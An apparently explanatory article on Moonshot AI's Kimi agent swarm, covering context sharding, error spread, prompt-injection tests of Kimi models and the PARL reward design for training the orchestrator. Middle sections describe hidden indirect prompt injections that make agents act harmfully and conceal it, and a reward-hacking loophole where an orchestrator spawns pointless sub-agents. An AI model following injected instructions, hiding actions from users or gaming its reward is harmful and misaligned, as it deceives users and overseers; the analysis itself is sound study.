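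Moonshot hasn't disclosed how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's, so the orchestrator may have trained with 300 sub-agents, or with far fewer before Moonshot raised the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* therefore treats the K2.6 figures as evidence of what the product can do, not of how Moonshot trained it. Most of the academic training methods in that survey use runs of 10 to 100 steps in total, so training on runs of 4,000 steps would be a notable achievement.

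Moonshot hasn't explained why it chose 300 and 4,000. The help page for K3's swarm still lists the same two figures, although K3 has a new and much larger design, and KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here's What I Found* notes that Moonshot published no new ones. The maximum had risen earlier without a change in architecture, so Moonshot may set it according to server capacity or the cost of a run, though the company may simply not have updated the figures. It has also never published how often customers' tasks come close to either number.

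## What the orchestrator sees of its sub-agents' work

Each sub-agent holds only its own part of the task's material and returns only a single message, so the orchestrator sees the results but very little of the material behind them. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, calls this context sharding.

The Kimi Team calls sharding "proactive" because the orchestrator divides the material before any context window fills up. With a single agent, the harness acts only when the window is nearly full, and then it has to delete something.

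### What a single agent deletes

Moonshot AI used two forms of context management when it tested K2.6 as a single agent. On WideSearch and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it used hide-tool-result, which drops old tool results but keeps the agent's reasoning. On BrowseComp it used discard-all, as it had for K2.5. The K2.5 swarm scored somewhat higher there than a single K2.5 agent using discard-all.

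Many research tasks don't need either. On DeepSearchQA, another test of web research, Moonshot ran K2.6 with no context management and counted a question as failed if it overflowed the context window. K2.6 got 83 percent of the questions right, so at least that many fit into one window.

### A hundred documents

Suppose a user uploads 100 reports of 20,000 tokens each and asks which side effects of a drug they mention. The reports total two million tokens, more than seven times the size of K2.6's context window. An agent working alone can read 12 of them and have about 22,000 tokens left for its instructions, reasoning and answer.

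Discard-all is nearly useless here, because an agent that hasn't saved its findings to a file will probably read the same dozen reports again. With summaries, the agent gets to the end, but its notes on the first report are rewritten about eight times, and each rewrite can drop a detail. Hide-tool-result works much better. If the agent writes 500 tokens of notes on each report as part of its reasoning, the harness can delete the reports and keep the notes, which add up to 50,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the window.

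With a swarm of 100 sub-agents, the orchestrator also ends up with 50,000 tokens. Each sub-agent reads one report, which takes up less than 8 percent of its context window, and returns 500 tokens, so 97.5 percent of the text never reaches the orchestrator. In this example, sharding leaves out as much text as truncation, although the Kimi Team contrasts the two methods.

Sharding also lets the 100 sub-agents work at the same time and gives each one plenty of room to reread its report before deciding what matters. The single agent, however, can connect reports. When it reaches report 80, it may recognise a clinical trial from its notes on report 12 and realise that both reports describe the same patients. With sharding, no sub-agent sees both reports, so the orchestrator can catch the overlap only if both sub-agents name the trial in their messages.

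*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general drawback of using several agents. A single agent has one continuous memory, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages, which loses some of it. The orchestrator can assign a sub-agent to find a missing detail, but according to the K2.5 tool definition, every assignment launches a new agent, which would presumably have to read all 20,000 tokens again.

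A single agent can also avoid compressing its history. *KVMem* (2026) tested a system that stores up to a million tokens of an agent's history and loads a relevant selection of up to 128,000 tokens at a time. A model with 27 billion parameters solved more tasks with this system than with a 256,000-token window and repeated compression, and it generated fewer tokens. This supports Moonshot's criticism of lossy summaries but weakens its argument that avoiding them requires multiple agents.

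### Three hundred reports

Sharding saves space in the sub-agents' context windows, but their reports take up space in the orchestrator's. If 300 sub-agents all report into one window of 262,144 tokens, each has room for fewer than 874 tokens, or about 670 English words. The K2.5 swarm had a window of about the same size but at most 100 sub-agents, so each had room for about 2,600 tokens, three times as many.

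The real allowance is smaller because the orchestrator's own text also takes up space. If each of the 300 assignments is 150 tokens long, together they take up 45,000 tokens. If the orchestrator's instructions, reasoning and final answer take up another 30,000, about 620 tokens remain for each sub-agent's report.

The orchestrator's context window can hold the sub-agents' reports for many jobs. A report listing three YouTube creators, with a subscriber count and a one-line description for each, might take 150 tokens, so 300 such reports would fill only about a sixth of the window. But the window is too small for long documents. The Kimi Team's in-house benchmark includes writing tasks of more than 100,000 words, or about 131,000 tokens. If the sub-agents sent their chapters as messages, the chapters would take up half of the window, and copying them into a final document would take up the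 other half.

### Files, merged reports and larger windows

The sub-agents could instead save their work as files in a shared workspace and send back only the file names and a short summary. A few lines of code can then join the chapters without the orchestrator reading them. Moonshot almost certainly does this for some finished products. In one of its examples, K2.5's swarm collected more than 200 Paul Graham essays and sorted them into six folders. At a plausible 3,000 tokens each, the essays total 600,000 tokens, more than twice what fits in the orchestrator's context window. In the *Wukong* demonstration, the sub-agents cut video clips for a web page, and they couldn't have sent those clips back as text.

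It is less clear whether sub-agents also keep notes and evidence in files that the orchestrator or another sub-agent might consult later. Moonshot describes something similar only for Claw Groups, whose agents have a "shared operational space" and can exchange intermediate results.

Reports could also be merged in stages, though Moonshot has not described doing this. If 300 sub-agents each write 3,000 tokens, the total is 900,000. Fifteen more sub-agents could each condense 20 of these reports into one of the same length, which would leave the orchestrator with 45,000 tokens to read. This works only if the original reports don't pass through the orchestrator first. With the K2.5 tools, every sub-agent's message goes to the orchestrator, so the swarm would need shared files here as well.

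K3, which now runs the swarm, has a larger context window than K2.6, at 1,048,576 tokens according to SemiAnalysis. The maximum is still 300 sub-agents, so an even split would give each almost 3,500 tokens. People who run K2.6 still have the smaller window.

A shared workspace can also discourage agents from pursuing their own ideas. *SwarmResearch* (2026), which describes a system of coding agents that search for better solutions to open-ended problems, argues that agents who can all see the best solution so far will all try to improve it instead. The system therefore starts some agents with fresh context windows, and only the lead agent gets an overview, with a summary of each attempt and its score. The lead agent can rely on short summaries because a test has scored every attempt, whereas a summary of a medical report has no such score.

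### Mistakes the orchestrator can't see

Suppose the sub-agent assigned report 37 reads only the first ten pages, misses a table of side effects in the appendix and writes "no serious side effects reported." Another sub-agent invents a percentage. Both messages look like the other 98. The orchestrator may notice an error if a figure is absurd or contradicts another report, but it has nothing to check a plausible mistake against when no other sub-agent has read the document.

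The orchestrator could open some of the documents itself. After 50,000 tokens of reports, it has room for about ten. If five of the 100 reports contain a mistake and it picks ten documents at random, it has a 42 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. It would most likely do better by checking surprising or important claims, though this wouldn't help it notice what a report left out.

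*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple formal model of the problem. If each of *n* sub-agents makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody checks their work, the chance of at least one error in the result is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 sub-agents and a 5 percent error rate, that chance is 99.4 percent. An orchestrator that catches a share *d* of the errors reduces *p* to *p*(1 − *d*). If it catches 80 percent of them, the chance that at least one remains is still 63 percent.

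In the model, the whole task fails if even one error remains after checking. That is reasonable for a medical review but too strict for a table of YouTube creators, where the same checking would reduce the expected number of wrong rows from five to one.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, testing 260 configurations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and matched their computing budgets. In "independent" teams, a program simply joined the agents' outputs. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and reviewed the results, much as in Kimi's swarm.

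The study found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp, single agents already failed on 68 percent of the questions, so no team could fail even 1.5 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* mixes up the two measures by defining amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities and then citing 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its model.

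Teams with an orchestrator still did better than independent teams. On BrowseComp-Plus, the centralised teams did about as well as single agents, while independent teams did 35 percent worse than single agents. It therefore seems to matter that the orchestrator reads its sub-agents' reports critically. However, Kim and colleagues did not test a Kimi model, and Moonshot hasn't shown how carefully its orchestrator reads the reports.

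*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how a single error spreads through agent teams built with six popular frameworks. The experimenters planted a false statement in the instructions of the agent that starts the work and measured how many agents adopted it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, even in some teams that had a reviewer or a quality-assurance role. When an agent received the statement from several others, the repetitions reinforced one another.

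Kimi's swarm is better protected than that against errors by sub-agents, because the K2.5 sub-agents don't exchange messages and so can't pass mistakes to one another. It is worse protected against errors by the orchestrator, because a single one can reach all 300 sub-agents at once. If the orchestrator misreads the drug's name and copies the mistake into every assignment, the 300 reports will agree with one another and all be about the wrong drug. The experiment is closer to this case, since it planted the error where the work begins.

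In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in the messages they receive, then used the results to predict how errors would affect a whole team. They tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team and ten settings. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Moonshot has not published a similar test of K2.6, though one would be easy to design. One could give the orchestrator 100 reports, ten of them false, and count how many of the false claims appear in its answer.

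### Instructions hidden in web pages

An attacker can also mislead a sub-agent by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the attack works, the sub-agent follows the instructions as if they came from the user instead of treating them as information. It might then recommend a product the attacker sells, or use its tools for something the user never asked for.

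The largest test that includes a Kimi model is a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the agent's final answer. For instance, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

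Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K2.5, it was 4.8 percent. The organisers then replayed a selection of attacks that had worked on at least one model. Of these, 30 percent succeeded against K2 Thinking and 35 percent against K2 without reasoning, which suggests that reasoning helps a little.

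The organisers required participants to hide the attack because users tend to look only at an agent's final answer. That requirement makes the competition especially relevant to a swarm, because the orchestrator also sees only final answers, up to 300 of them, and not the steps behind them.

The risk also grows with the number of pages the swarm opens. If each of 300 sub-agents opens nine pages, the swarm opens 2,700. If three of those pages contain attacks that each succeed 4.8 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 14 percent. The three pages are a guess, and the success rate is probably too high for ordinary browsing, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and real attackers rarely have either advantage.

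Sharding offers some protection because the hostile page stays in one sub-agent's context window, and the orchestrator, which directs all the sub-agents, never has to read it. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this general kind, which keep untrusted text away from the part of a system that decides what happens next. The protection is incomplete because the sub-agent reports back in free text. A hijacked sub-agent can put a false claim or a new instruction in its report, and the orchestrator has more reason to trust a report it requested than a random web page.

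### Safety tests of K2.5 and K2.6

Independent tests of the newer models are few, and they cover single agents. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a May 2026 test that placed prompt injections in local documents. The attacks succeeded against K2.5 in 12 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for GLM-5, 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Opus 4.6. K2.5's result represents only six successes in 50 cases, so its true rate could easily be as low as 6 percent or as high as 24 percent.

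CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used K2.6 for comparison when it evaluated a rival Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which agents handled emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions. The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks and used the most effective one for each situation. They also ran a program that kept developing new attacks against each model.

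None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged it probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, but less resistant than the closed American models it tested. By that judgement, K2.6 is probably easier to hijack than GLM-5.2, but the wording doesn't indicate by how much. CAISI ran K2.6 on its own servers without extra filters, as a company that downloads the weights might. Moonshot's hosted swarm may have further protections.

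In its K2.6 launch post, Moonshot claims "enhanced safety awareness during extended research tasks" but gives no measurement of it. The company's in-house test of always-on agents covers coding, messaging, research, scheduling and memory, but has no security category. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on what the model can do in cyberattacks, so it is more useful for judging how much damage a hijacked K3 agent could cause than how easily someone could hijack one.

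### Sub-agents as checkers

Moonshot expects productive disagreement among independent sub-agents, which requires at least two of them to look at the same thing. In the example with 100 reports, each sub-agent has its own document, so they have nothing to disagree about.

A full K2.6 swarm could assign three sub-agents to each document. If each has a 5 percent chance of a mistake and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is about 0.7 percent. The expected number of wrong entries then falls from five to less than one. However, the swarm would read six million tokens instead of two million and use all 300 sub-agents, so each report would again be limited to 874 tokens. The real improvement would also be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

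Having three sub-agents vote is a poor defence against a hostile page, because all three read the same page. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on the more resistant models worked again at least half the time when repeated on the same model. If an attack works exactly half the time, independently on each run, it fools a majority of three sub-agents as often as it fools one. But the three would disagree in three cases out of four, so an orchestrator would learn far more by investigating every disagreement than by counting votes.

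The most direct evidence on checking sub-agents' work with K2.6 comes from Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models. Bhabra's *The swarm that designs itself* describes Doubleword's open-source imitation of Kimi's swarm and a security audit of 512 files of the company's own code, totalling 2.4 million tokens. The sub-agents could read files but not change them, and the harness accepted their findings only in a fixed format. The harness also tracked which files no sub-agent had reported on, so another wave of sub-agents could cover them without the orchestrator having to judge whether any had been skipped.

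Doubleword then gave each suspected flaw to a separate agent with instructions to refute it. These agents rejected about half of the findings, but some of those may have been real flaws, because the agents had to reject anything they were unsure about. Bhabra doesn't report how many real flaws they rejected or how many false ones they accepted. Doubleword added this stage itself. In Moonshot's published design, the orchestrator reconciles the reports on its own, and its K2.5 instructions include no step in which a second sub-agent checks the first.

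## How the orchestrator was trained to delegate

A swarm depends heavily on how its orchestrator divides the task, because the orchestrator can only merge reports on subtasks it has assigned. Moonshot used Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL) to train K2.5 to divide tasks. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* describes this method.

PARL uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm as the rest of K2.5's training. The algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. In ordinary training, an attempt consists of one agent's text and tool calls, but in PARL it can contain the work of a hundred agents, so the Kimi Team had to decide which of them should learn from the score.

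### Frozen sub-agents

Training updates only the orchestrator's parameters. The sub-agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The training program treats their reports much like web pages, as input the orchestrator reads and reacts to.

The Kimi Team gives two reasons for this. One is the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out which agent's decisions raised or lowered the reward. Suppose 100 sub-agents each research a YouTube niche, but the orchestrator did not tell them that the user wants creators who post in English. Their combined table scores badly even though every sub-agent followed its instructions. If the sub-agents learned from that score, training would discourage good searches. If five sub-agents made up their subscriber counts and the table still scored well, training would encourage them to make up more.

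Even with the sub-agents frozen, the orchestrator loses reward for errors it didn't cause, such as a sub-agent misreading a page despite clear instructions. These errors affect good and bad plans alike, so they should largely average out over many attempts.

The other reason is stability. If all the agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others that keep changing. For example, the orchestrator might learn that a sub-agent can handle four companies, while the sub-agents learn to search more thoroughly and run out of steps after two. Moonshot AI compares the swarm to a football team in which only the coach is learning, because the team would fall into chaos if all the players changed tactics at once.

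The drawback is that PARL can't train the sub-agents to work better as part of a team. They don't learn which details to report to the orchestrator, or that reporting only two creators is better than inventing a third. The orchestrator can only compensate by giving them clearer instructions.

To save computation, the Kimi Team first trained the orchestrator with smaller models as sub-agents, then switched to larger ones. It hasn't published the models' sizes or when it switched. Training with small sub-agents might lead the orchestrator to assign simple, well-explained subtasks. That is useful unless the orchestrator then divides the work more finely than larger sub-agents need.

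*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes PARL as "frozen-then-joint" training, which suggests that the sub-agents were also trained at a later stage. The Kimi Team describes no such stage. The "frozen-then-joint" description may come from a misreading of the switch from small to large sub-agents.

### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

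The Kimi Team calculates the orchestrator's reward as follows:

r = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the swarm did the task. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for creating sub-agents and r_finish for the share of them that complete their subtasks. The weights λ1 and λ2 determine how much these two extra rewards count.

If r_perf were the only reward, the orchestrator might never learn to delegate. At first, it is bad at writing assignments and merging reports, so its attempts with sub-agents often score lower than its solo attempts. Training then makes delegation rarer. Once a group contains only solo attempts, comparing them can no longer show that delegation would have been better. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse. The r_parallel term counteracts it by rewarding delegation while the orchestrator is still bad at it.

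That allows reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The orchestrator could create dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and discourages it with r_finish, since sub-agents with vague or impossible assignments tend not to finish.

Users want a good result regardless of how many sub-agents produce it, so the Kimi Team gradually reduces λ1 and λ2 to zero during training, leaving only r_perf at the end. Serial collapse can return if the weights fall too early, but keeping them high for too long gives the orchestrator more practice at creating sub-agents for their own sake.

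### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the orchestrator tries three plans for filling in a table of 40 companies. All the numbers in this example are invented. The r_parallel score rises with the number of sub-agents and reaches its maximum of 1 at 25 sub-agents. Both weights start at 0.5.

- **No delegation:** The orchestrator works alone and fills in half the table before it reaches its step limit.
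- **Many empty sub-agents:** It creates 100 sub-agents with instructions such as "look into the market", and only 10 of them finish.
- **A few useful sub-agents:** It creates 10 sub-agents and gives each four companies. Nine finish, but early in training the orchestrator makes mistakes when it merges their reports. By the end of training, it has learned to merge them properly.

| Plan | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf, early | Total reward, early | Total reward, late |
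|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Many empty sub-agents | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| A few useful sub-agents | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

Early in training, working alone has the highest r_perf, so that term alone would push the orchestrator towards serial collapse. If only r_parallel were added, the 100 empty sub-agents would score highest, with 0.80 against 0.60 for the useful ones. Adding r_finish as well puts the useful ones ahead. With these numbers, they would score highest even without r_parallel, with 0.85 against 0.50 for working alone, because an orchestrator that creates no sub-agents gets nothing from r_finish either.

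The early average is 0.80, so training makes the useful plan more likely and solo work less likely. It also makes empty sub-agents slightly more likely, because their 0.85 is just above the average. Once solo attempts become rare, the average rises. In a group with one useful plan and one attempt that uses empty sub-agents, it is 0.95, so training then makes empty sub-agents less likely.

The r_finish term has a loophole, because a sub-agent can finish a pointless subtask. Suppose the orchestrator asks 100 sub-agents for today's date. All of them finish, so even with an r_perf of 0.3, the plan earns 1.30 early in training and beats the useful plan. In this example, the useful plan overtakes it once both weights shrink below about 0.14, even if the orchestrator has not become any better at merging reports.

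The Kimi Team hasn't published enough detail to show whether K2.5's orchestrator could exploit this loophole. It gives no exact formula for r_parallel or r_finish. The first might count all the sub-agents in a run or only those working at the same time. The second might count a subtask as finished when the sub-agent sends back any message, or only when a grader approves the result. The team also hasn't published the weights' starting values or how fast they shrink.

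The Kimi Team also limits each attempt by its critical steps, which count only the slowest sub-agent in each stage. In the launch post for *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot describes this limit as a bottleneck that makes working alone impractical. The limit gives the orchestrator a reason to keep delegating after λ1 reaches zero. But it does little to discourage pointless sub-agents, since 100 agents looking up the date at the same time barely add to the critical steps.

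None of the three terms measures how much computation a plan uses. Once the weights reach zero, a plan with 100 sub-agents scores the same as one with 10 if both produce equally good tables within the limit. The Kimi Team did reward K2.5 in other parts of its training for using fewer tokens. One such method, tested on K2 Thinking, shortened that model's output by 25 to 30 percent with little loss of quality. The Kimi Team doesn't specify whether PARL used a token budget, or whether the sub-agents' tokens would have counted towards it.

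### Tasks that favour delegation

The orchestrator can learn to delegate from the reward only if delegation helps with the training tasks. The Kimi Team therefore wrote artificial tasks that are hard for a single agent to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some require a wide search of many independent sources, and others require a deep search, in which the model follows several lines of reasoning and combines them only at the end. Others involve analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files, and the Kimi Team later tested the swarm on both kinds of work in its in-house benchmark.

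The tasks contain no instruction to work in parallel. Moonshot AI's example of a wide search is checking the weather in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou at the same time. This is a weak example because one agent could send all three queries in a single batch.

The published notes on `assign_task` include advice to launch several agents at once. If the Kimi Team used these notes in training, the orchestrator still received that advice in every attempt.

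An orchestrator also has to learn when not to delegate. If every training task favoured parallel work, it would learn little about this, because delegating would nearly always give better results. The Kimi Team says the orchestrator learns from feedback whether to work in parallel at all, but it doesn't describe any PARL tasks on which working alone is better. K2.5 practised working as a single agent in other parts of its training, which may have helped.

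### Running 100,000 agent tasks at once

Training on whole swarms takes a lot of computing capacity. The Kimi Team's software runs each agent as a separate task and lets any task start others. According to the technical report, it can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, each with its own tools and an isolated environment to use them in.

That is the capacity of the entire training system. A full swarm, with one orchestrator and 100 sub-agents, takes up 101 tasks, so the system could run about 990 full swarms at once. If the model attempts each problem eight times (a number made up for illustration), that is enough for about 120 problems.

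The number of sub-agents changes as the orchestrator learns to delegate, so the Kimi Team can shift computing capacity between the orchestrator and the sub-agents during training. One slow swarm could leave much of the system idle, so the software also supports partial rollouts, in which it sets aside an unfinished attempt and continues it in a later round.

Long attempts can also make training unstable. The model may change between writing an attempt and being trained on it. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training program therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and ignores the token if the two differ too much. If the limit were a factor of two, for instance, the program would ignore a token whose probability had risen from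 10 to 25 percent. The Kimi Team considers this rule essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

### What the training curves show

The Kimi Team published two curves from PARL, one for accuracy on the training tasks and one for the average level of parallelism. Both rise steadily during training, so the orchestrator evidently avoided serial collapse and got better at these tasks.

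It is harder to tell why parallelism rose. The orchestrator earned a reward for creating sub-agents, so parallelism would probably have risen early on whether or not it helped. If it stayed high after λ1 and λ2 reached zero and the extra rewards ended, delegation was probably helping the orchestrator finish its tasks. But the Kimi Team doesn't say where on the curves that point falls.

The Kimi Team also left out the comparisons that would show what each part of the method contributes. A run without r_parallel would show whether serial collapse happens, and a run without r_finish would do the same for spurious parallelism. Another run could keep the reward weights constant. The most useful comparison would be with a version of K2.5 that has the same two delegation tools but no PARL training. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the swarm's advantage over a single agent comes from PARL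 and how much from simply having sub-agents. Outsiders can't easily run these tests because, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out, Moonshot hasn't published the full details of the algorithm.

Moonshot AI credits PARL for the K2.6 swarm as well, but its explanation of the method closely follows the one for K2.5. Moonshot hasn't said how K2.6's training differed or published any new training curves.

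### Training the sub-agents as well

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons for a much smaller system. The researchers trained a lead agent and its sub-agents together, using the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B for both roles. They created 20,000 training tasks whose answers were tables of facts and mixed them with ordinary search questions. The lead agent could start up to 10 sub-agents at a time.

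They then tested the system on WideSearch. The table shows its item F1 score, which combines the share of the system's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found.

| Item F1 on WideSearch | One agent | Lead agent with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 28.1% | 40.0% |

Adding sub-agents to the original model raised its score by 11.1 points, and training the whole team added another 8.8. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding sub-agents, before the model was trained to use them. The same could be true of K2.5, although a model 250 times as large may behave quite differently.

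Training mattered more as the team grew. With the original model, the score started to fall at 10 sub-agents, probably because the lead agent couldn't sort out their conflicting answers. The trained team's score kept rising up to 10. This supports Moonshot's view that an orchestrator needs training to manage a large team, but the experiment stopped at a tenth of K2.5's maximum.

Xu and colleagues also tested the trained model as only the lead agent or only the sub-agents. Each setup improved the item score by about the same amount, and using the trained model in both roles worked best. For getting entire rows right, trained sub-agents helped more than a trained lead agent. Freezing the sub-agents may therefore have made K2.5 somewhat less accurate. Any loss is probably smaller than in this experiment, because K2.5's sub-agents came from a much more capable model.

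The joint training gave every agent in a run the same credit, which the Kimi Team wanted to avoid. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell a bad plan from a sub-agent's mistake. They also found that training became very unstable if sub-agents could create their own sub-agents, but that it worked when they allowed only two levels. Even for this small model, training took about 3,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips, and generating the attempts took up nearly 90 percent of each training step.

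They dealt with serial collapse and spurious parallelism without extra rewards. The lead agent's only tool starts sub-agents, so it can't do the research itself, though it could still use one sub-agent at a time. To discourage useless sub-agents, the training program averages over the agents in each run. Without this averaging, a run with 11 agents could affect training more than five times as much as a run with two. PARL doesn't have this problem because it never trains on the sub-agents' text.

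Credit assignment is easier when a program can check each sub-agent's work. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) trains one model to direct a search of a large image and to inspect parts of it, with separate rewards for the two roles. The training images have labels for the relevant regions, so a program can check what each sub-agent reports. That would be difficult in PARL, where the orchestrator creates the subtasks during the run and nobody has prepared answers for them.

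*E³-Orch* (2026) keeps the other agents frozen, as PARL does, but compares the orchestrator's decisions more directly. It continues a run several times from the same point, with a different decision each time, and scores the outcomes. PARL scores whole runs, so a good first round of assignments gets the same credit as a bad second round in the same run. *E³-Orch* also takes cost into account, as does *AOrchestra* (2026), which has a trainable orchestrator too. With a cost term, 10 sub-agents would score higher than 100 if the results were equally good.

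Another difficulty is that K2.5's orchestrator learns how a subtask went only when the sub-agent has finished. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a sub-agent can pause to ask the orchestrator for an adjustment, then continue with its earlier work intact. A sub-agent with an unclear assignment could ask about it immediately instead of spending 50 steps on the wrong search.

### Delegation by prompting alone

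Some systems skip this training and instruct an existing model to act as an orchestrator. *SwarmBench* tested ten models this way on eight kinds of task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, at 50.5, and K2.5 came ninth with 32.8. But only GPT-5.4 beat K2.5 on two tasks that depend heavily on assigning the right work to the right agent: finding the cause of a software failure and exploring a map for treasure.

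This is a poor result for a model trained as an orchestrator, but it isn't a clean comparison between training and prompting. The harness differed from the one K2.5 had learned to use, and other developers may have trained their models to delegate without disclosing it. Still, the result suggests that what K2.5 learned from PARL doesn't transfer easily to a different harness.

Prompts can also include lessons from earlier runs. *SwarmBench* describes a method called SwarmExp, in which a language model turns records of those runs into reusable plans, practical tips and notes on what each available model does well. Adding these to GPT-5.4's instructions raised its score from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long texts. The score hardly changed on questions about many documents.

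GPT-5.4's lessons also improved the scores of four other models, none of them K2.5, in 14 of 16 cases. Using these lessons takes far less compute than reinforcement learning because it doesn't change the model's parameters. But the lessons came from runs on SwarmBench, so they may be less useful for unfamiliar work. The notes on the available models helped the most, and they would matter less in Kimi's swarm, where all the sub-agents use the same model.

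Prompting works better with some models than others. In one experiment, *SwarmResearch* reduced the orchestrator's job to choosing which earlier solution the sub-agents should try to improve. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with that, so the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and MiniMax-M2.5 for the sub-agents. The full system, which used Claude Code and spent $50 per task, beat CORAL, another multi-agent system, on 10 of 15 tasks and matched it on two.

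A strong model may also gain little from a team. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested coding agents on machine-learning projects. In some runs an extra prompt encouraged the agent to delegate, and in others three agents worked in parallel. Running three agents improved the best solution found, but the system often failed to select it, so the submitted solutions were no better overall. The study concludes that coordinating several agents matters less for today's strongest models when they already work in a good coding environment. Machine-learning projects are hard for a swarm, though, because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next.

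## How much time parallel work saves

Moonshot advertises the swarm as up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The figure comes from a test of K2.5 on WideSearch, and its significance depends on how Moonshot measures elapsed work.

### Critical steps

When sub-agents work at the same time, the total number of steps shows how much work they did but not how long it took. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* therefore uses critical steps, by analogy with the critical path of a project, the longest chain of jobs that have to follow one another. It divides a run into T stages and adds them up:

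CriticalSteps = Σ (from t = 1 to T) [ S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ]

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one. S_sub,i(t) is the number of steps sub-agent i takes in the same stage, and only the largest of these numbers matters.

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps, one for the orchestrator and 30 for the longest job. If the orchestrator splits that job into two of 15 steps, the stage takes 16 critical steps, although the sub-agents still take 52 steps in total. Adding ten jobs of five steps each doesn't change the number of critical steps, because they all finish before the longest job.

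| Sub-agents' jobs | Total sub-agent steps | Critical steps | All steps divided by critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 and 30 steps | 52 | 31 | 1.7 |
| 10, 12, 15 and 15 steps | 52 | 16 | 3.3 |
| The same four, plus ten of 5 steps | 102 | 16 | 6.4 |

Jobs rarely split so cleanly. If both halves of the 30-step job begin with the same four steps to find the right website, each half takes 17 steps and the stage takes 18.

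According to Bhabra, Doubleword's imitation of the swarm logs the ratio in the last column as its speedup. That ratio is misleading when some of the work is unnecessary. The ten extra jobs nearly double it without getting the user an answer any sooner. The speedups in *SwarmBench* have the same problem, because their baseline is also the swarm's own work done in sequence. A better baseline is a real single agent, which might never have done the ten extra jobs.

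Moonshot AI explains critical steps with a house renovation in which the tiler, carpenter, electrician and plumber all start at once, and the slowest trade determines how long the work takes. The example is poorly chosen, because a tiler who starts before the plumber has finished may have to remove the tiles. Critical steps measure time well only if the jobs in a stage are independent.

### The WideSearch result

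The Kimi Team compared the K2.5 swarm with a single K2.5 agent on WideSearch by measuring how long each took to reach a given item F1 score. The swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and the speedup grew as the target score rose from 30 to 70 percent.

*Kimi K2.5* gives the times as multiples of a baseline it doesn't define, so readers can't convert them into minutes. The single agent's time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7.0 times the baseline, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6.

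The Kimi Team calls the swarm's time "near-constant", which overstates the result. The swarm's time rises with the target, but by a smaller factor than the single agent's. If 0.6 and 1.6 are the swarm's times at the lowest and highest targets, as the published speedups suggest, its time grew by a factor of 2.7. The single agent's time grew by a factor of about 3.9.

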